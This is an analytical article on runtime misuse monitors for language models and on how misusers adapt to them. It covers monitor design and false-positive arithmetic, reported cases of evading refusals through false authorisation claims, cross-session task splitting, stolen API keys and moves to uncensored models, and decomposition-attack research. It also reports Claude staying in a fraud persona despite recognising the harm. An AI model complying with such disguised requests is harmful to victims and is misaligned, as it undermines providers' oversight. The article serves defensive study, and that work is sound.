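# How misusers adapt to runtime monitoring of AI systems

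## What a runtime misuse monitor does

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, forbid certain uses, including getting help with weapons, fraud and attacks on computer systems. They enforce these rules partly with runtime misuse monitors. A monitor is software, separate from the model, that reads live traffic between users and the model and flags, blocks or escalates suspected misuse. Some misusers give up when a monitor blocks them, but others change how they work, and providers then have to change the monitor.

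### The path of one request

A deployed model is itself one of several safeguards against misuse. Developers use feedback from people or other AI systems to train it to decline harmful requests. This refusal training works most of the time. With no production monitors running, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, responded harmlessly to 96.34% of single harmful prompts across 16 policy areas and seven languages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's models, concludes that training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse and describes separate input and output classifiers as standard for the most advanced models.

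An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the model's answer. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's classifiers are versions of Claude, each prompted or trained to detect one type of violation, and that several can run at once during a conversation. Together they must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Running a second language model over all that text uses computing power and can slow down the reply.

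Developers have turned to checks on internal activations, the numbers a model computes while turning a request into an answer, mainly to reduce costs. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text, and it adds little expense because the model has to compute them anyway. The safeguards against cyber misuse on Claude Opus 5 combine a probe with a language-model classifier. The probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to the classifier, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. The more expensive classifier therefore reads only a small part of the traffic.

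A flag need not end in a block. Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt in the middle of a conversation to steer the reply away from, say, working malware, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether. Staff also investigate patterns of violations after the fact, and may warn the account holder or close the account. OpenAI has tied account history back to the model's own behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained that model to refuse a broader range of risky requests from users whom it has flagged as potentially high risk. (OpenAI also monitors Astra's use of software tools for misalignment, meaning harmful conduct by the model itself. That is a different job from catching misusers, though the machinery is similar.)

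Acting against an account is less precise when the account belongs to a business that resells access to its own customers. Anthropic lets these businesses choose whether to pass on an identifier for each end user. Without identifiers, it is harder for Anthropic to work out which user was responsible. Anthropic also advises the businesses to warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules.

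### Blocking in real time and detecting afterwards

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards lists "real-time classifier guards" and "offline monitoring" as separate measures. A real-time monitor can prevent harm, but it must classify text within moments, using only what exists so far. Offline review has more time and more material. In Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account. This can reveal conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. Anthropic's investigators also look for unusual spikes in account activity and compare their records with outside reports of abuse.

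Offline review cannot undo a completed attack. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, illustrate this with a simulated transcript of an AI agent, a model that works through many steps using software tools. At message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails out the stolen data. A flag at message 71 would help the provider close the account, but the data would be gone. A flag at message 1 would have no evidence behind it. A flag is useful in the stretch between, which Pramod et al. call the harm window.

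### View, cadence and score

Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by three design choices. The view is the part of the traffic that the monitor reads. The cadence is how often it gives a judgement, such as after every message or only after the agent's messages. The scoring function turns what the monitor has read into a suspicion score, which ran from 1 to 10 in their experiments.

What a monitor can see determines which kinds of misuse it could detect. A per-request monitor reads only the current request or exchange. A stateful monitor also uses evidence from earlier requests to judge the current one. A cross-account monitor is a stateful monitor that pools evidence from different user accounts. Each step up in what the monitor sees requires more computing and storage, and puts more of the users' private activity under surveillance.

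The scoring function is easier to overlook. Pramod and colleagues compared two monitors that both read the whole conversation up to the current point. One rated the intent behind the tasks so far, and the other rated the agent's latest action. They tested both on prompt injection, in which a third party tries to redirect an agent by placing instructions in content it reads. The intent-rating monitor scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from benign transcripts. The action-rating monitor scored 0.985. The malicious instruction also appeared in the benign transcripts, which were benign because the agent had ignored it, so a monitor that reacts to alarming text cannot tell the two kinds apart. On harmful tasks that the user had split into pieces, the two monitors were almost level, at 0.960 and 0.952.

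### Thresholds, errors and rare events

The provider sets a threshold, the suspicion score at which the monitor flags a case. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more honest users. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Judging a monitor requires both rates, since one that flagged everything would have perfect recall but would also flag every benign case.

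Both rates also depend on what counts as a case. For the Opus 5 classifiers, Anthropic counts individual harmful examples. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) counts whole campaigns, and treats a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. The same monitor could score very differently under the two rules.

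Timing complicates recall further. When Pramod and colleagues allowed false positives on up to 10% of benign transcripts, most of their monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful split tasks at some point, but placed the first flag inside the harm window in only 14% to 50% of them. Almost all the misplaced flags came early. I̶t̶

 is debatable how much that should count against them, because an early block still stops the attack. But the authors found that many of these flags fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and a monitor that reacts so readily is likely to stop honest users at the same point.

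What counts as a false positive can be just as unsettled. Pramod and colleagues built transcripts in which the model refused at the first harmful step, and counted any flag on them as an error. Even monitors that rated the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most of the models tested. Such flags are mistakes if the provider wants to interrupt only harmful actions, but they are useful if it wants to know which accounts keep asking for harmful things.

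Misuse is rare, which limits monitors more than any detail of their design does. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

The monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and buries them among about 100,000 false flags. Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

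recall × base rate ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful. When the base rate is this small, the false-positive rate dominates the result. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 benign conversations in every million.

Test conditions tend to be much easier than real use because attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks into 10 or 100 times as much benign traffic. At 100 to 1, about 47% of the flags from the hypothetical monitor above would be correct. They also report that a standard monitor catches essentially all attacks confined to one conversation, with a false-positive rate of 5% per session. That is a good result for research, but the same rate applied to 10 million conversations would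 produce about 500,000 false flags.

Adding a second stage of screening reduces the number of false flags. Suppose a second classifier examines the flagged conversations in the example, clears 99% of the benign ones and keeps 90% of the harmful ones. That leaves 81 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, which human reviewers could plausibly work through, but it misses nine more harmful conversations. The 99% figure is generous, because the benign conversations that reach the second stage are the ones that resembled misuse closely enough for the first classifier to flag them.

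A stricter monitor would therefore catch more misuse but also interrupt more honest users. If a lower threshold raised recall from 90% to 95% and doubled the false-positive rate, the provider would catch five more harmful conversations and interrupt another 100,000 honest ones. The hardest cases are dual-use requests, which serve legitimate and harmful purposes equally well. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, because programmers do this to make their own software safer, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where it is more useful to attackers. The company acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs, and it offers exemptions to security professionals who apply. For Claude Fable 5.1, a model with greater cyber capabilities, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would continue to block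 some benign uses.

### How much a missed request matters

Recall treats every miss alike, although some answers give a misuser nothing new. Misuse uplift measures the difference. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it for a set of harmful tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*).

Uplift is the share of tasks that an attacker completes by attacking the strong, guarded model, minus the share that a weaker model with no safeguards completes when the attacker simply asks it. If an attacker completes 55% of the tasks with the guarded model and 50% with the weak one, the uplift is only 5 percentage points. Uplift can be negative when the guarded model refuses tasks that the weak one would have completed.

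Older safety tests can be too easy to measure uplift as defined here. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that after a simple attack on their refusal training, most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Success on tasks that weak models can do is little evidence of what a stronger model adds. The team therefore generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only the 1% or so that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and capable models without such refusals could answer. Measured uplift still depends on the choice of weak model, and theirs included one with only 7 billion parameters. If they had used a better unguarded model, the measured uplift would be smaller even though the monitor was the same.

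### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker is a misuser who changes method in response to the monitor. A score on a fixed test set overstates the monitor's value against such a person. Recall is the share of harmful cases the monitor catches among those the testers happened to collect, but an adaptive attacker looks for cases the monitor misses and can keep using any kind that works. A monitor with 90% recall on the test set may therefore catch almost none of the harmful requests it receives a month later.

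An attacker can sometimes get past a monitor just by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of passing, an attacker with 22 attempts would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. He would also collect about 20 flags, which is why blocking and account action depend on each other. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that good results on their benchmark suggest a monitor will catch unintentional policy breaches, but don't measure its robustness to an intentional adversary.

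Tests that let the attacker respond to the safeguards give much better evidence than a fixed test set can. In one of Anthropic's internal evaluations, an automated attacker can call the guarded model up to 400 times, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. It had a very low success rate against Opus 5's safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 100 hours attacking the same safeguards and completed one of the example tasks, using an approach specific to that task. It found no new universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that defeat a system's safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. These results cover only the attackers who took part, and Anthropic says it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

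Misusers adapt in six main ways. They can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless (decomposition). They can spread the work over several accounts, so that no single account's history contains all of it. They can hide the purpose of a request, or their own identity, when an honest user might have sent the same words. They can put harmful content in channels other than typed text, such as images, files, retrieved documents and tool outputs. They can send requests to learn what the monitor blocks (probing). Finally, they can move to a model with weaker monitoring or none (displacement), such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring.

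## How misusers have adapted in documented cases

Published evidence about misusers comes mainly from AI providers' descriptions of accounts they have banned and from attackers' own files, which security researchers sometimes obtain. Providers and researchers both use words like "evasion" and "bypass" for different kinds of behaviour. Some misusers disguise their purpose from the first request. Others ask openly, then change their method after a refusal or a ban. Still others take the refused work to a different model.

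A change that follows a refusal is direct evidence that the misuser was responding to a safeguard. A disguise in the first request is weaker evidence, because it might reflect an earlier refusal that nobody recorded, or it might just be how that person usually works.

### Disguise from the first request

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of misuse based on attackers' prompt logs, the records that AI coding tools keep of what users ask. The logs came from attackers' computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. No provider's monitor led the researchers to the attackers.

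One of the attackers' most common methods was to claim that they owned the equipment they were attacking. Others described their work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Some split risky work across several sessions and files, and some saved a claim of authorisation that carried over from one session to the next. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Cisco Talos concluded that most of the attackers could get the models to comply, and that this held across different companies' products.

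Some refusals in the same logs worked better than this conclusion suggests. When novices asked for help testing other companies' systems, the models often refused to help without proof of authorisation. Another user said he was testing the defences of his home network, and the model built him a basic tool for flooding a target with traffic. It began to refuse later, apparently as signs accumulated that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. By then he had the tool, but he understood little of its code and had to argue with the model at length for every repair. The late refusals made the misuse slower and more tiresome but did not prevent it.

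A more capable group planned for refusals in advance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, it built an automated attack toolkit called Hephaestus, which the firm Oasis Security analysed. The toolkit described tasks in neutral language and divided each operation among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which held the whole objective. Cisco Talos found evidence of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that the models had resisted. The toolkit's design counts as adaptation even though the logs contain no refusal that prompted it.

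The espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered on its own platform and reported in November 2025 had a similar structure. Software outside the model coordinated the attack and handed Claude small tasks that looked innocent by themselves. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of banned accounts, later compared the campaign with other attacks. It had compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries, and it received the maximum risk score of 100. Yet it used only 30 distinct attack techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users had each used about as many, and some low-risk users had used more, so a monitor that counted suspicious techniques would not have singled it out. The campaign stood out because an AI agent carried out one stage after another and decided for itself what to do next.

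Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's threat report for September, contains a rare comparison between open and disguised requests from the same person. An Iranian user worked through free accounts in 16 organisations to build malware and a fake login page. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when he split the project into ordinary-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so the size of the effect is unknown. The split requests may also have asked for less dangerous things, which would explain some of the difference.

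In a fraud case from the same report, a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played many of the supposed human members. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The company did not need to split up the work to hide the fraud, because its instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges to customers. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. A few times its reasoning identified the harm, but it went on with the reply anyway. Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access, which Anthropic often disrupts by looking for account abuse rather than by judging the content of conversations.

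Some attackers accessed models under other customers' identities. Software usually connects to a commercial model with an API key, a credential that identifies the paying customer. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole such keys during break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack further organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with the legitimate owners' traffic. He targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. Anthropic points out that stolen keys also have resale value and make someone else pay for the computing, so their use doesn't prove that the thief was worried about monitoring. Stolen keys still weaken monitoring, because a stateful monitor would record the attack as part of an honest customer's history.

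### Changes after a refusal or a ban

There is less evidence of misusers responding directly to a safeguard, but several cases in the September report describe both the refusal and what happened next. Anthropic took these cases from its own records of accounts it later banned.

| Operation | What Claude refused | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | To name real people as militants, in order to provoke security action against them | Attributed claims to anonymous sources instead |
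| Commercial election manipulation in Malaysia | Several requests, including work on a document it identified as political defamation | Negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability |
| Surveillance by Chinese security bodies | To produce a weekly report for suppressing dissent | Asked again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets |

All three users kept their aim and changed the request, with unequal success. The propagandist in the Central African Republic had to give up the most dangerous part of what he wanted, so the refusal reduced the harm even though the operation continued. The Chinese user obtained a list of people to target.

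When a second attempt succeeds, the new wording may not be the reason. Language models can answer the same request differently on different occasions, and in another of the Chinese surveillance cases Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. Some of these users might have succeeded by sending their original request again. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to send both versions many times and compare the refusal rates, which a threat report is not designed to do.

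These examples also concern the model's own refusals more than the separate monitors around it. Cisco Talos, for example, describes a bulk-mail operator who overcame a model's objections by making one unverified claim about where his address list came from.

Talos does not name the model involved, and a log on the operator's computer might not show whether the provider had flagged his account for review. Such logs are good evidence of what a model will answer, but much weaker evidence about offline monitoring.

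Misusers also adapt to bans. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news. Anthropic says he rotated them to avoid both detection and the platform's usage limits, so the number of accounts does not show how many times he had been banned. The company expected him to return and built detection around his behaviour, which a new account would not change. Other operators did come back. A platform that resold access to biology researchers was running again within days of a ban, and a large campaign to copy Claude's abilities moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic closed the first.

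### Moves to another model

Cisco Talos describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. He spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent went on to copy an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users. To the first provider, this would have looked like a success, because its model kept refusing and the requests stopped.

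Using several models is not by itself a sign of displacement. The dating-app company used Claude for conversation, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. Anthropic describes these as separate roles, and nothing in the case suggests that a refusal led the company to divide the work this way. Because of the division, each provider handled only part of the fraud.

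### A year of banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show whether misusers as a group are changing. Guru and colleagues tried to measure this with 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The team summarised what each user did and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observed actions. Each user also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

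The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The median user employed 16 techniques in both halves, but the kind of help users sought changed. Developing attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searching for accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a move from preparing attacks towards carrying them out.

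They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. As a hypothetical example, say 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk misusers are active in each half of the year. In the first half, the provider catches 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk misusers, so 33% of those caught are higher-risk. In the second half, it again catches 200 low-risk misusers, but improved detection finds 250 higher-risk ones. The higher-risk share rises to 56%, even though the misusers have not changed.

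A more capable model could also raise the score, even if users kept asking for the same things, because the model's contribution counts towards it. The rise is therefore a reason for concern about the accounts that Anthropic catches, but it doesn't show that misusers are adapting to monitors.

In the study, 84.4% of users employed techniques that the catalogue classes as "defense evasion". These are mostly ways of hiding from the victim's security software, so the figure does not show how many users tried to hide from Anthropic. A Russian espionage group in the September report used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic treats this as a serious change in the economics of attack, because defenders can no longer count on a new detection to slow an attacker down. But the group's success against security products also does not show how well it could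 evade a runtime misuse monitor.

### What the cases imply about undetected misuse

Providers can report only the misuse they know about. Of the nine influence operations in the September report, Anthropic found seven through its own detections and investigations and two through outside tips. A group that investigates Russian influence operations pointed it to the Central African case, and OpenAI's warning about a returning misuser on OpenAI's platform led it to a network in Kenya. Anthropic's monitoring had apparently not exposed either operation before the tips. The share of operations that monitoring misses can't be calculated from these cases, because the report could not include operations that neither Anthropic nor any outsider noticed.

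Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and says that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to classify. A user who sent a few careful requests and left would be less likely to qualify.

The attackers in the Talos study made a different mistake by leaving their files where researchers could find them. Both ways of finding misusers probably catch careless people more often than careful ones. This may be why the study found no sophisticated encoding, since people who use more elaborate methods may also protect their logs better. Or the attackers may not have needed such encoding, which would suggest the safeguards are weak. The study is good evidence that simple methods often work, but poor evidence that misusers as a whole rely on them.

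Selection can also make safeguards look less effective than they are. Someone who asks for malware, is refused and gives up leaves little to describe in a threat report. The published cases therefore overrepresent people who persisted, and we cannot use them to estimate how often a refusal ends an attempt.

The sources also have commercial interests. Cisco sells security products, and Axios reports that a researcher in its Talos group advised companies not to trust the models' guardrails and to build their own protections. Anthropic has the opposite incentive, to show that it catches misusers, so its admissions that Claude complied after repeated requests are more convincing, and its claims to have disrupted an operation deserve more caution. A ban ends the use of an account, but the provider often cannot see what the operator does next.

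Misusers' own records can also be unreliable. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their achievements. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI could not confirm all the achievements they claimed, and the operators had asked the models to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved.

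In the Malaysian case, the operator's software recorded millions of views and other interactions for one politician's account, but Anthropic could not verify those figures. A provider can observe requests for propaganda or malware much more reliably than it can observe the effects of the output.

A better estimate of undetected misuse would need two independent ways of finding misusers. Suppose researchers identified 100 misusers from exposed logs, and the providers found that their monitors had already flagged 40 of them. That would suggest the monitors catch about 40% of misusers of this kind. The rate for misusers in general would probably be lower, because the carelessness that exposed these misusers' logs would also have made them easier to catch.

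## Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests

Some of the misusers described above got more help when they made smaller requests. The Iranian user, for example, had more success after he broke his project into ordinary-looking web work. Splitting a task this way is called decomposition, and the pieces are called sub-requests.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a harmless project. Someone building a robot might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. None of the questions needs to mention a robot, but the person can combine the answers to build one. A misuser does the same with a task that the model would refuse if it were requested all at once.

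### What counts as a decomposition

Pramod and colleagues define decomposition formally. Let *h* be the harmful goal and *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>k</sub> the sub-requests, and read ⊨ as "achieves". Then

{*q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>k</sub>} ⊨ *h*, and *q*<sub>i</sub> ⊭ *h* for every *i*.

A harmful task counts as split if the sub-requests together achieve the goal and none does so alone. This definition is broad because it doesn't require each sub-request to be harmless. It would cover a person who asked for ransomware in one message and a list of hospitals in the next, though a monitor could catch him on the first message. It would also cover almost any large harmful project, since few people get everything they need from one request.

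Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use stricter conditions for DecompBench, their set of test tasks for AI agents. The whole task must be harmful and require several dependent steps, each harmless when read alone. It must also be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, because an attacker who could use such a model would have no reason to split the task.

Splitting a task differs from jailbreaking, which keeps the forbidden request but changes how the user presents it so that the model answers something it should have refused. A model that resisted every jailbreak could still answer every sub-request, because honest users ask the same things and deserve answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues argued on these grounds in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) that resistance to jailbreaks gives a false sense of safety. People can assemble dangerous knowledge from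 parts that have legitimate uses, so checking each answer separately misses what someone could infer from several of them. Glukhov and colleagues also concluded that any proper defence would make the model less useful to honest users.

Gradual escalation can be confused with decomposition because both can take many messages. In escalation, the user begins with mild requests and moves in small steps towards one that the model would have refused at the start. The last request is harmful in itself, and the earlier ones make the model more willing to answer it. Sending each message in a new conversation would distinguish the two methods, because the model would probably refuse the last message of an escalation, but it would answer every piece of a decomposition if each looked harmless on its own.

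Most sub-requests are dual-use, but a single dual-use request is not a decomposition, even if the user plans to misuse the answer. A student and a poisoner might each ask the same question about a toxin and then leave. The user's purpose is hidden from the monitor, and there may be no other requests to connect the question with.

### Where the pieces go

An attacker can send all the pieces in one conversation or spread them more widely. This choice determines who could in principle reassemble them.

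| Pieces spread over | Who or what could read all of them |
|---|---|
| One conversation | A monitor that reads the whole conversation |
| Several sessions on one account | A stateful monitor that keeps evidence between sessions |
| Several accounts | A cross-account monitor |
| Several companies' models | No single provider |

Spreading the pieces over several accounts makes the attack especially hard for the provider to deal with because benign users also send some of the same requests, as *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out. A provider that links accounts too readily will mistake honest users' unrelated questions for parts of a single attack.

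In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how an attack's success depends on the way its pieces are delivered. They took two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon, that an expert had divided into pieces. They gave the same pieces to nine models in three ways, with 20 runs for each combination of model, project and delivery method. On average, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs when all the pieces arrived in one message, 26% when they arrived one by one in a conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the pieces became more separated, which suggests that the models were less able to recognise the project.

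For those averages, Isak and Dressman counted an attack as a success if it obtained at least half of the project's components, so a successful attacker could still have much left to do. Splitting also made no meaningful difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, where the attacks failed either way. The result shows that separate sessions help attackers against some models, but two projects are too few to tell how many.

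In another form of decomposition, the pieces accumulate in a codebase that the defender can inspect. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents with sets of three ordinary-looking work tickets that together introduce a security hole. Isak and Dressman report that the attacks succeeded 53% to 86% of the time, and that AI reviewers approved about a quarter of the vulnerable changes. When a user instead combines answers from separate chats, only the user has the finished product, and the provider has to reconstruct it from logs.

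### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks and fuel outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before it exploded. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning, according to NHPR's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025), and the sheriff called this use of AI a "game-changer".

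Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues open their study of covert misuse with this case. They write that he asked about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than asking directly how to build a bomb. Lawler reports in *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* that police slides showed he also asked about explosives and how to detonate them, so his questions were more direct than that list suggests. He asked them over about one hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*. None of these sources mentions a refusal, a disguise or a second account.

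The case loosely fits the formal definition, because no single question could have produced the attack but the answers together seem to have helped. It is uncertain how much they helped. An assistant sheriff considered ChatGPT instrumental, but investigators had not established what set off the explosion. The case fits the stricter definition poorly, because several of the questions were openly about explosives. There is also no sign that Livelsberger divided a larger request to get it past a safeguard. He seems to have been searching for information in the ordinary way, one question at a time.

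The explosion is therefore poor evidence that misusers adapt to monitoring. It is also weak evidence of misuse uplift: OpenAI said the information was already public and that ChatGPT had added warnings, and Lawler found that most search methods would turn it up. *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025) reported that experts disagreed about how much concern the case deserved. But whether a user is deliberately splitting a task or just searching, a single question about fireworks law gives a per-request monitor almost no evidence of misuse. An hour of such questions read together would have looked much more alarming.

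### Fifty questions that weak models could not answer

Brown and colleagues tested deliberate splitting on biology questions that were both dangerous and hard. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset to make them more harmful, producing 4,800 candidates (an appendix describes three rounds of generation with 7,500 in total). The team kept the 4,042 on which several capable models, all willing to answer, agreed. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of these. Finally, the team kept only the 50 that weak, unguarded models got wrong in at least four runs out of five. The answer key came from agreement between models, not from experts, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

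In the splitting attack, a weak model with 7 billion parameters split each question into pieces, sent them to a guarded model, and used the replies to choose an answer. The team compared this with asking directly and with four kinds of jailbreak, allowing each attack 12 calls to the guarded model per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, which the team calls the misuse rate. The last column is for an improved version of the splitting attack.

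| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting did far better than any jailbreak on GPT-5, which refused almost everything when asked directly, and clearly better on o3. Jailbreaks did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which already answered most of the questions. Splitting did only slightly better on GPT-4o, and the differences on the two Claude models were within the margins of error of 2 to 3 points. Splitting seems most useful against models that refuse firmly and resist jailbreaks, which is the kind developers have been trying to build.

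The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates what the attacker gained from GPT-5. The questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% of them right. GPT-5 scored below chance only because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, and an attacker who met nothing but refusals could still guess. If the attacker knew a fraction *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.506,

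which gives *k* ≈ 0.34. On that reading the attack found the answers to about a third of the questions, rather than half.

In a control experiment, the weak model split the questions and also answered the pieces itself, scoring between about 28% and 33%. GPT-5's replies therefore added roughly 20 percentage points. That is a substantial gain on questions chosen for their danger, but choosing the right answer from four options is much easier than working out a procedure and carrying it out in a laboratory.

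GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-requests, so evidently many of them did not look harmless. The attack still worked because the weak model could use the answers it received.

The gain also depended on how weak the attacker's own model was. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, in place of the small one. It answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help, an uplift of zero. With Llama-3.1-405B the uplift was 37 points, partly because that model refused many of the questions when asked directly, which lowered its starting score. All these models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence about how splitting works than about what information any current model would provide.

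### Recognising a single piece

The same team tested whether a classifier could pick out the pieces. They measured this with AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small safety classifier | Split requests | Jailbreaks |
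|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The released classifier ranked the harmful sub-request higher in only 60 of every 100 such pairs. Training improved its results on both attacks, but it still did much worse on split requests, even though it had been trained on pieces produced in exactly the same way. A real provider would rarely know the attacker's method so precisely.

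The test was demanding, however. The benign examples were pieces of other biology questions that models readily answer, so the classifier had to separate two sets of technical questions on similar subjects. The harmful pieces would probably be easier to tell from recipes and homework. The team also labelled each piece by the question it came from. An innocent question about cell culture would count as harmful if it came from a dangerous question, and a classifier could not be expected to detect that from the text. A defence that also used the user's earlier requests did better.

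### The price of splitting

Splitting can make the answers worse. Brown and colleagues found that on ordinary biology questions GPT-4.1 was willing to answer, the attacker got fewer right by splitting them than by asking directly. Each piece has less context than the whole question, and the weak model can make further errors when it combines the replies. On the refused questions, accuracy rose with the number of pieces, because asking directly got no answer.

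This comparison also shows that splitting did not help simply by making the models work through a problem in steps, which often improves their answers. If it had, it should have helped on the permitted questions too, and it did not. Splitting reduces accuracy, so it is worthwhile for the attacker only when the model would otherwise refuse.

Splitting may not reduce performance on longer practical tasks as it did on short questions. An agent asked to do everything at once can lose track of what it is doing, and someone who splits the task has already done some of the planning. DecompBench contains a hint of this. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training, refused 23.8% of the whole tasks and completed 15.7%, or about 21% of those it didn't refuse. When Kothamasu and colleagues split the tasks, it refused 1.8% and completed 32.0%, or about 33% of those it didn't refuse.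 Fewer refusals therefore explain only part of the improvement, though the comparison is rough because the tasks it refused may have differed in difficulty from the rest.

### Results on newer models

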